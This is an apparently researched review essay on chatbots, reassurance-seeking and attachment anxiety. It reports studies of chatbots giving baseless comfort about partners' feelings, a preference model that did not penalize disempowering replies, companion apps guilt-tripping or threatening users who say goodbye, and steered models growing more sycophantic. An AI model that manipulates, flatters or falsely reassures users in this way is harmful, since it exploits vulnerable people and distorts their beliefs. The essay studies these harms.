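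Each message would need a matching version that gives the same facts but comes from a securely attached user. Some scenarios should also contain strong evidence that the user's boyfriend is losing interest, so that comforting the user conflicts with being accurate. A set of messages about exams or money would show whether the chatbot reacts to attachment anxiety or to worry of any kind.

Such a test would require few resources. If a chatbot gave baseless reassurance to 10% of secure users and 60% of anxious ones, researchers could usually detect the difference with about ten replies to each version. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, they would need about 700 replies to each, spread over many scenarios so that one odd example doesn't decide the result.

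Replies alone still can't show where a habit came from, since a model could have picked up reassurance from the human writing it first learned from. To test whether approval taught it, researchers would compare the same model before and after preference training. They could also examine the reward model used in that training. They would give it the baseless comfort (A) and the honest answer (B), once after the anxious message and once after the calm one, and calculate

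$$D = (r_A - r_B)_{\text{anxious}} - (r_A - r_B)_{\text{calm}}$$

If $D$ is zero, training pushes the model toward comfort equally hard for both users, and if $D$ is positive, it pushes harder for the anxious one. In the simple model by Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the ratio of the anxious user's odds of receiving baseless comfort to the calm user's odds by $e^{\beta D}$. With $\beta D = 1$, a chatbot that initially treated both users alike would end up with odds 2.7 times as high for the anxious one. Outsiders can run this check only when a developer publishes its reward model, but the developer could run it in an afternoon.

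## Repeated reassurance-seeking in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI might be undermining people's judgment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They found some people asking the same worried question over and over. Tests with invented users cannot show whether real people seek reassurance this way. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so they could study conversations that outsiders cannot see.

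### How the researchers studied private conversations

The researchers did not read the conversations themselves. They used a method called Clio, in which language models do the reading and people see only summaries of large groups:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
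3. The same model described what had happened in the conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group, using typical phrases instead of exact quotations.

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the same scales. The two ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, so the label on any single conversation is only approximate.

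Three of the scales measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend sent only "ok" asks Claude about him. If Claude tells her that he definitely loves her, it may distort her beliefs, and the rating rules specifically count such confident claims about another person's feelings. If she adopts Claude's verdict that he is a bad person, it may distort her values. If she sends him a breakup message Claude wrote that she doesn't really mean, it has distorted her actions. The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did.

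The other four scales covered features of the user that might make harm more likely, including vulnerability, reliance on the AI and emotional attachment to it.

Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example suicidal or living with an abuser. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and more than 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

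### Conversations that went in circles

In one group of conversations, people used Claude as their main source of reassurance over roughly 50 to 200 or more exchanges. They kept asking versions of "will I be okay?", "does he care?" and "should I message?" even though Claude had already answered. Many admitted they were using it as a crutch and carried on. Most still regarded Claude as a tool and mentioned friends, partners or therapists, so they had not replaced people with it.

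Opus rated this group's attachment to the AI as moderate, so the severe figures exclude it. Sharma and colleagues do not give the group's size. They sorted about 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment into 65 groups, an average of 64 each, so this one was probably a tiny share of the 1.5 million. The summary also omits Claude's replies, so readers can't tell whether its answers were careful or baseless.

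Two other groups of conversations show more about the replies. In one, people cycled through the same doubts about their health, relationships, morals or schoolwork, with phrases like "are you sure?" and "just one more question". Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance compulsively, and many agreed but kept asking, some after promising to stop. When pointing out the pattern works, the conversation ends early and is less likely to be included in a group defined by endless repetition, so these conversations don't show that it never works.

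In the other group, people asked Claude to interpret glances, emoji and the timing of text messages, and it assured them that the other person loved them, sometimes giving a percentage. It treated ambiguous behavior as proof and failed to suggest talking to the person. More generally, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs were most often about what somebody else thought or felt.

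This method can also miss a loop because it examines each conversation separately. If the woman asks about her boyfriend four times on Monday and opens a new chat to ask again on Tuesday, Clio treats the chats as two unremarkable conversations.

### What users and a preference model approved of

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to their beliefs, values or actions.

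Approval was above average even when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. People can mark down an answer for hurting them only after they realize that it did, and someone who has just been told that her boyfriend loves her has no reason yet to think the answer hurt her.

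The ratings do not prove that people liked these conversations because of the risky answers. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The researchers then tested a preference model (the reward model used in preference training) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. The researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering replies among the selected answers hardly rose or fell. It would have fallen if the model had scored those replies lower than the others.

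In some cases it gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. One user, tired and hungry with a report due, asked Claude to "just decide for me". A reply that gave direct orders scored 0.838, while one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. If these scores work like those in standard preference training, raters would pick the first reply about 73% of the time. But telling a hungry person to eat seems to do little harm. The researchers' definition of disempowerment covers bossy advice as well as baseless comfort, and they admit that the model judging the replies was inconsistent. The test shows that training for honesty and harmlessness did not reliably penalize disempowering replies, but it does not show that the training rewarded telling anxious people they are loved.

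### Who was asking

None of Claude's users filled in the Experiences in Close Relationships (ECR) questionnaire, so nobody knows how many of those asking "does he care?" were anxiously attached. A securely attached person might ask it repeatedly during a breakup, and so might someone with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The attachment scale measures a bond with the AI, not fear of losing a partner, so it can't show which users were anxiously attached.

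Conversations with more vulnerable users had disempowerment potential more often, but this does not by itself show that Claude targets them. Vulnerable people also ask different questions. Someone in a crisis is more likely to ask what to do with her life than how to format a spreadsheet, and the question about her life leaves more room for a harmful answer. The rating rules also count the user's own behavior, such as handing over one decision after another, so a rating can rise even if Claude treats everyone alike.

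The approval ratings have the same limitation. They show that users can approve of potentially harmful conversations, but they combine all users, so they cannot show whether anxious users approve of reassurance more than others do.

The Claude data also cannot show whether repeatedly seeking reassurance made anyone worse. Clinicians have studied that question most closely in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

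### Why reassurance backfires in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts, urges or images, called obsessions. They try to relieve the distress through repeated acts, called compulsions. A man who fears he left the stove on might check it ten times, or ask his wife whether she saw him turn it off.

Her answer makes him less anxious. It also passes some of the responsibility to her, as *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains, because a fire would now be partly her mistake. But the relief fades when he starts to wonder whether she was really looking, and he asks again. Because he always gets an answer before he has to live with the doubt, he never finds out that the house would have been fine without one. So he goes on believing that asking keeps him safe, and he still feels the urge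 to ask.

The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, interrupts this cycle. The man might cook breakfast, turn off the stove once, leave the house and not call his wife. He expects a fire, or at least unbearable anxiety, but the house does not burn down and he finds that he can bear the anxiety.

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the leading theory of why this works. The patient learns a competing association between the situation and safety, which holds back the old fear without erasing it. This learning depends on the gap between what he expected and what happened, and he has to stay uncertain long enough to notice it. A text from his wife saying "it's off" would end the exercise too soon. When relatives regularly answer such questions, patients' symptoms often get worse and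 treatment tends to help less.

Zaboski and colleagues argue that the damage reassurance does depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, and how easily and how often a person can get it. A chatbot can answer in seconds, confidently and in detail, with almost no effort from the user and as often as they like. If the first answer leaves some doubt, the user can generate more until one fits. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that admits uncertainty should do less damage, and a husband who answered every question instantly and confidently would do as much damage as a chatbot.

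This is still a theory, and Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. They propose varying the speed and certainty of the answers while keeping the source the same, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of getting them from a machine. Existing chatbots may also handle OCD better than the theory suggests, since their behavior in Weilnhammer's audit was least concerning with the simulated OCD patients.

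### Reports from people with OCD

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) examined 100 posts about AI from an online OCD forum. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, including seeking reassurance, confessing and having the AI make decisions. Barkhuff reworded all the quotations to protect the posters' privacy.

Many of the posters recognized that they were seeking reassurance repeatedly and wanted to stop. One said that Google also gave reassurance but could not go into as much detail as ChatGPT, and that using ChatGPT felt like an addiction. Another had become more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT for reassurance and wondered whether it was the cause. But one poster said that it always helped end a spiral of obsessive worry.

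Some had switched to a chatbot to spare other people. One poster's friends seemed to think the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped, but the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead. This could make the problem harder to notice, and friends who might eventually have suggested getting help no longer have a reason to.

One user reported that ChatGPT "stopped answering my reassurance questions entirely", while another said that it had encouraged compulsions. It is unclear from the posts why their experiences differed, since they may have used different versions or phrased their questions differently. The first user's post shows that a general-purpose chatbot can refuse to keep giving reassurance. It doesn't show whether the refusal helped, because the user may have returned to ordinary life or sought reassurance from a search engine instead.

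Forum posts also can't show how common any of this is, because people are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, the forum's search ranked the posts by relevance, and Barkhuff classified them alone. Having OCD helped Barkhuff recognize what posters meant by words such as "confess" but may have influenced the interpretation.

### Three years of panic attacks

A much longer record comes from Pan, a researcher with panic disorder, which causes sudden attacks of intense fear that can feel like a heart attack. In *Can I Trust My Body?*, Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026) reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms that Pan had between 2023 and 2026. He used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He classified 792 of its replies about panic and related symptoms by their main purpose. Of the 636 with a clear purpose, 114 were mainly meant to reassure him and 97 to interrupt his compulsive checking. The rest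 explained symptoms, suggested something to do or assessed whether he needed medical help.

In one episode he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and feared he might suddenly die. ChatGPT told him that this reading alone did not mean an emergency. He measured again and got nearly 160. Half an hour later he reported that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT responded to the word "finally" by telling him that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then admitted that he had measured more than 30 times. ChatGPT called this anxious reassurance-seeking and told him to follow his doctor's advice about when to measure, and to seek urgent care if new or worsening warning signs appeared. He eventually felt better without medication, but the records don't show whether he stopped checking.

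Advice about when to stop checking could turn into more reassurance. In January 2026, ChatGPT told Pan that he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within a certain range for two or three days and no warning signs appeared. He immediately asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said yes and gave him another set of criteria. In an earlier episode, when his panic had begun to ease, ChatGPT listed the dangerous side effects of a sedative he had just taken as prescribed, which gave him new symptoms to look for.

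Some answers helped for much longer. When his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke, ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the numbness returned, and he doesn't remember it troubling him after autumn 2025. He could use the explanation again, whereas being told he was safe applied only to that moment. But in the same conversation, ChatGPT mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which current first-aid guidance advises against.

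Pan also called friends and family much less often during attacks. This felt to him like growing independence, and he still talked to them when he was struggling. They sometimes did things ChatGPT could not, such as staying with him or encouraging him to take off the watch he used to check his heart rate. His counselor worried that ChatGPT agreed with him too readily and that relying on it could lead him to withdraw from people.

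Pan's full-blown attacks became much less frequent over the three years, but he was also receiving counseling and medication, so ChatGPT may have contributed little to the improvement. He classified all the replies himself, and his coauthors never inspected his private records. His experience shows that the same chatbot can encourage checking, interrupt it and teach someone to need less of it, but one case cannot show what usually happens.

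### What carries over to attachment anxiety

*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) defines excessive reassurance-seeking as turning to someone who seems to have relevant information in order to feel more certain of being safe from harm. The man with the stove fits this definition. An anxiously attached woman who asks her boyfriend whether he loves her wants information too, but she also wants his attention and warmth. These are part of what she is afraid of losing, so his answer can give her some of what she needs.

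A chatbot cannot give her his attention, and it has little information either. The odds that he loves her, after she hears a "yes", are

$$\frac{P(\text{loves her})}{P(\text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{loves her})}{P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{doesn't})}$$

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her boyfriend loves her, and that he would say yes 99% of the time if he did and 70% of the time if he didn't. His "yes" should raise her estimate to 68%. A chatbot that says yes 95% of the time in either case should leave it at 60%, however often she asks. The chatbot can help by pointing out evidence she has overlooked, but the same evidence can help only once or twice. When she asks a chatbot about him for the tenth time, she is therefore more like the man with the stove than like someone seeking comfort from a partner.

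The cycle of relief and renewed doubt probably carries over, because anxiously attached people also tend to doubt the reassurance they get. The long-term harm is less certain. The new parents in Arriaga's study who felt reassured did not become more anxious, and reliable responses might even calm an anxious person.

The treatment for OCD may apply less well to relationship fears than the cycle of reassurance-seeking does. In OCD, the patient usually overestimates the danger, so he learns by waiting that the disaster doesn't happen. But a boyfriend who sends one-word replies may really be about to leave. If the woman puts her phone away and waits, she may learn that she can bear a night of not knowing, but she may also find out in the morning that he is leaving her.

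Refusing to answer could also hurt someone who fears rejection, because it may feel like another rejection. Even in OCD, withholding reassurance has provoked strong reactions from patients and distressed their families in studies cited by Halldorsson and Salkovskis, who compare it to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively.

They suggest helping people seek support, meaning encouragement or help coping with distress, instead of reassurance. For the woman at midnight, "He surely loves you" is reassurance, while a supportive reply would be "Waiting like this is hard, and I can't tell you how he feels. What would help you get through tonight?"

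She might not accept this support. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with severe health anxiety, and those with health anxiety did not report seeking support. Someone who wants to know whether her boyfriend loves her may likewise find help with her feelings irrelevant. If she did accept the support, she could come to depend on it and return every night to have a chatbot help her through the wait.

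## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

A company that earns money from conversations has a reason to keep users talking when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. According to *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), 11% to 20% of users said goodbye to the chatbot, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did after long conversations.

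### Replies to a goodbye

The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, for 1,200 farewells in all. They sent the farewells from a prepared list, although they call them "real farewells" in the paper's abstract.

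PolyBuzz's chatbots gave manipulative replies to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie's to 57%, Replika's to 31%, Character.AI's to 26.5% and Chai's to 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, gave no manipulative replies. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

These figures depend on what counts as manipulation. The most common type was a reply such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning any harm. Replies in which the chatbot claimed that the user's departure would hurt it, or described physically holding the user back, are harder to defend. These two types together made up at most 13% of the replies on the five apps.

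De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and got either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

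| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
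| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fit several types. A sixth type, in which the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.

All five replies kept people talking longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The increase is so large mainly because hardly anyone writes back after an ordinary goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat for about 80 seconds longer.

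Users kept talking for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who got the hint were curious, while angry users tended to send a few short replies. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. When the chatbot, Jessie, claimed to need them, about a fifth of those who answered pushed back, but more than half were polite. One participant comforted it by saying, "You have been more than enough."

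The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship. The researchers tested no other difference between users' situations. They did not measure attachment style, so the experiments cannot show whether it changed the effect.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

Most of the people in those experiments were talking to a chatbot that was new to them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were 18 to 25, in relationships that lasted one month to two years. All 16 gave interviews of about an hour, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, while others had formed a romance with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

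Several companions claimed to need the user. One woman told her AI boyfriend every morning that she loved him, but the chatbot kept asking whether she meant it or was only there because it met one of her needs. She swore that she did love him, but said "he just wouldn't believe me" and concluded that he was insecure. Another user told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. The companion replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking what worried it.

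The first of these companions behaved much like a person with attachment anxiety, asking for reassurance and then doubting it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists "high attachment anxiety" as a harmful trait that a companion itself can have, along with a tendency to make users feel protective. An earlier study of Replika, *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), found that some users came to believe their companion needed them, and linked this belief to harmful dependence.

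Other companions made users work for affection. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. Another companion objected when a woman mentioned her real boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she traveled to see him, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else.

Companions most often kept users in the conversation in a less dramatic way, by ending message after message with a question. One man told his companion, which ran on Grok, that its words had made him feel better. It asked him to describe the feeling and said it had "all the time" for him. When another user was leaving for school, the companion asked to hear all about it that night.

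The worst case involved a woman who wanted to break up with a Character.AI companion that had insulted her and told her what to wear. It replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the companion was not real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, which the woman did not know when she chose it. The threat may therefore have come from the role that user wrote rather than from any intention of the company, although the company ran the service that delivered it.

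Chen and Hiniker describe companions as "designed to hold onto their users", but their interviews and chat excerpts show only what the companions did, not why. A company's instructions, training on users' approval or a character description written by another user could each produce a clingy companion. The accounts also show that this behavior happens but not how often, because the researchers recruited the 16 participants partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

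### Why such messages may work on a fear of abandonment

Neither study measured attachment anxiety, and nobody seems to have tested whether anxiously attached people find it harder to leave a companion app that discourages them from leaving. Attachment theory gives some reasons to expect that they would.

Suppose the woman whose boyfriend sent only "ok" also has a companion app. When she says good night to her companion at midnight, it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" She has spent the evening looking for a sign that somebody wants her, and the message gives her one. She would also have to leave the companion as she fears her boyfriend will leave her, which could feel cruel even if she knows that the companion is software.

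Conditional affection might influence her even more. Anxiously attached people tend to respond to distance by trying harder to restore closeness. If an AI boyfriend blocks her after an argument, she may keep writing until it forgives her, as she does with her real boyfriend. A more secure user might decide the app is not worth the trouble.

A claim of need might instead make an anxious user more willing to leave. It was the least effective of the five manipulative replies, and many people found it off-putting. An anxious user might react the same way, or might feel wanted and be content to stop for the night. But participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually requires a closer relationship. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how someone would react after talking to the same companion every night for a year.

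The effect could also vary widely between users. People who got the claim of need sent an average of 0.70 more messages than those who got a plain farewell. That average could mean that everyone sent 0.70 more, or that the most anxious fifth sent 2.5 more and everyone else sent 0.25 more (0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.70). Responses did vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 messages around an average of 0.93, but the published results do not show who sent the most. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with an attachment questionnaire beforehand.

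Even if anxious users did respond more strongly, the apps would not necessarily be targeting them. In the test of six apps, the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, on new accounts or in fresh chats. The chatbots had almost no information about the user to adapt to, so these replies look like default behavior that any user might get. This behavior could still hurt anxious users more than others.

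An adapted message would depend on what the app had learned about the user. For example, an app might record that the woman stayed the last three times her companion claimed to need her, and use that line more often with her than with users who had left anyway. The test of new accounts cannot rule this out. The companion that sent jealous notifications used details of a woman's life, but nothing she described suggests that it had detected an insecurity.

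Users' choice of character can also affect how clingy the messages they receive are. On an app with thousands of characters, someone who fears abandonment may prefer a devoted, jealous one. That user would then get clingier messages than other users, even though the app treats everyone who picks that character alike. Long chat histories, such as those that Replika and Character.AI users have donated to researchers, are better suited than a test that ends after one goodbye to distinguishing the effect of this choice from adaptation by the app.

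### When a companion changes overnight

Companions can also hurt users by becoming colder or less intimate. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and other colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model many ChatGPT users had grown fond of.

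The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Any unpopular update might increase negative posts, but posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

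These were people who cared enough about a chatbot to post about it, and the researchers relied on their posts without clinical assessments. De Freitas acknowledges that the reactions may partly reflect the kind of person who posts, such as someone with few friends offline. Possible reasons for the smaller reaction among ChatGPT users include OpenAI's advance notice of the update and the fact that most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship.

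In a 2026 working paper, De Freitas argues that a sudden update can make a dependable companion inconsistent. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, companion apps are unusually easy to get attached to because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. If an update then changes how the app responds, the user may become anxious.

The comparison to inconsistent care fits some app changes better than others. A man who has told his Replika about his day every evening for a year, and always got a warm reply, may find one morning that it rejects his affection. If it keeps rejecting him, the experience is more like a breakup. The care becomes inconsistent if the warmth returns for a week and then disappears, or if a filter blocks some affectionate messages and lets similar ones through. He then has a reason to keep trying, because he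 can't predict which reply he will get. Nobody seems to have measured users' attachment anxiety before and after such changes, so it is unknown whether they make people more anxious.

De Freitas's paper also describes companions as "figures who appear to require" care. This apparent need adds to the distress of losing one, because a user who feels responsible for her companion loses a source of comfort and may also believe that she has let the companion down.

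Grief over a change to a companion app is not a result of exploitation when the company gains nothing from it, which is usually the case. Sometimes the change is meant to protect people. The Associated Press reported that one woman cried for days over the loss of her AI boyfriend after China tightened its rules on AI companions (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, ABC News, 2026). Companies could soften such losses with warnings or a planned ending, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (*"Death" of a Chatbot*, 2026) found no platform that had designed an ending.

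### How longer conversations earn money

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" a goodbye. The strength of that temptation depends on how the app makes money. If it shows advertisements, each extra minute brings in a little money. If it sells messages, each extra message brings the user closer to paying. If it charges a flat monthly fee, an extra message only adds to the company's computing bill, unless it makes the user more likely to renew.

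The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her used an app that gave her a limited number of free messages each day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your ..." she told Chen and Hiniker, and then she had to pay for more. Her account is the clearest link in either study between a companion's behavior and a payment, but it does not show that the company made the character quarrelsome to sell messages.

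If an app charges a monthly fee, pleading with users to stay could lose the company money. If the fee is $10 and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If clingy goodbyes raised cancellations to 12%, the average payment would fall to $83. The real effect is unknown, because the people who rated their intention to quit were imagining a fictional app. But their answers suggest that physical restraint and claims of need would drive users away, and that promising one more thing to say would not. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore prefer the promise, which also kept people talking the longest.

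In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls tactics that people don't notice "particularly pernicious" and says people are not very good at detecting this one. His data only partly support that. When asked directly, people rated the promise as more manipulative than a plain farewell, though they may be less likely to notice it in the middle of a conversation. According to De Freitas's 2026 summary of the research, people who suspected manipulation were less likely to stay out of curiosity, so noticing seems to help.

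Keeping users' attention does not guarantee profit. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. In December, the company chose a buyer for the app, its models and 21 million user accounts for $24.7 million, or about $1.18 per account, subject to a court hearing. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the deal and the lawsuits the company faces. A new owner could change the characters again, or feel more pressure to earn money from each account.

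### Company responses and what users gain

None of the companies behind the five apps seems to have published a reply to the farewell study. Character.AI did restrict its service for users under 18, first limiting them to two hours a day and then phasing out open-ended chats. A commentary in *Psychiatric Times* (2026) describes how these restrictions also caused distress. Young users wrote that they had lost the only "person" who listened to them.

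Their distress suggests that some people value these apps highly. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man whose family did not understand him, said that talking to his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Companions do not always discourage other relationships. When a woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that this might be good for her but added that she would always have it to come back to.

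Surveys also find benefits. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 users in mainland China. Those who were more attached to their companion were less lonely (β = −0.32) and reported greater well-being (β = 0.41). Less lonely users also took part in more social activities offline. This was a one-time survey, so people who were already doing well may have found it easier to enjoy a companion. It also probably missed people who had quit after a bad experience.

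De Freitas's earlier research found that AI companions made people feel less lonely, and he does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself. He thinks companions could, at least in theory, provide the benefits without manipulating users. Flourish lets users leave without pressuring them to stay, but the farewell study did not measure whether it made them less lonely.

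## Two randomized trials of month-long chatbot use

People in the farewell experiment talked to their companion for less than half an hour, which is too short to show whether an affectionate chatbot leaves them better or worse off. Two teams have run four-week trials in which they randomly assigned each person a chatbot, so a chatbot could not look harmful merely because unhappy people had chosen it.

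*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the larger study, with 3,534 British adults. It used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and varied how strongly the model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user.

### Turning warmth up and down

While a language model reads a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which it recalculates in one layer after another before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own list at one of these layers:

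$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of zero, the model is ordinary Llama. A positive dose makes it warmer, so that it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user, while a negative dose makes it formal and impersonal.

To find $v$, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one meant to build a relationship with the user and one meant to avoid it. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They left the rest of the model unchanged. If someone mentioned a bad day, the coldest version might ask what information they needed, while the warmest might say it had been worrying about them.

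Telling the model to be warm would have been easier than steering it, but users can override an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests before the trials, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but they still cannot fully separate the effects of the model's warmth from the effects of its agreeing with users.

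In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of them finished. Each person got one of five doses. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, such as health or relationships, and half debated British policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

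### Less appeal, more sadness at parting

The table compares the warm versions (doses above zero) with the cold ones (doses below zero) in the month-long trial. All ratings ran from 0 to 100, and stars mark statistically significant differences.

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4* |
| How likeable it was | +5.4* |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0* |
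| Feeling understood by it | +10.3* |
| Reliance on it | +2.7* |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5* |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8* |

Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by the sadness rating. The difference of 6.04 points is modest next to an average rating in the 40s. It also comes from a comparison with versions colder than ordinary Llama, so it does not show how much sadness a typical chatbot causes.

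Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers suggest that open displays of emotion and claims of lived experience can put people off, as nearly human robots do. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28, so developers were moving toward the dose that produced the most attachment.

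Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging and felt less understood by them. Yet separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster in the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

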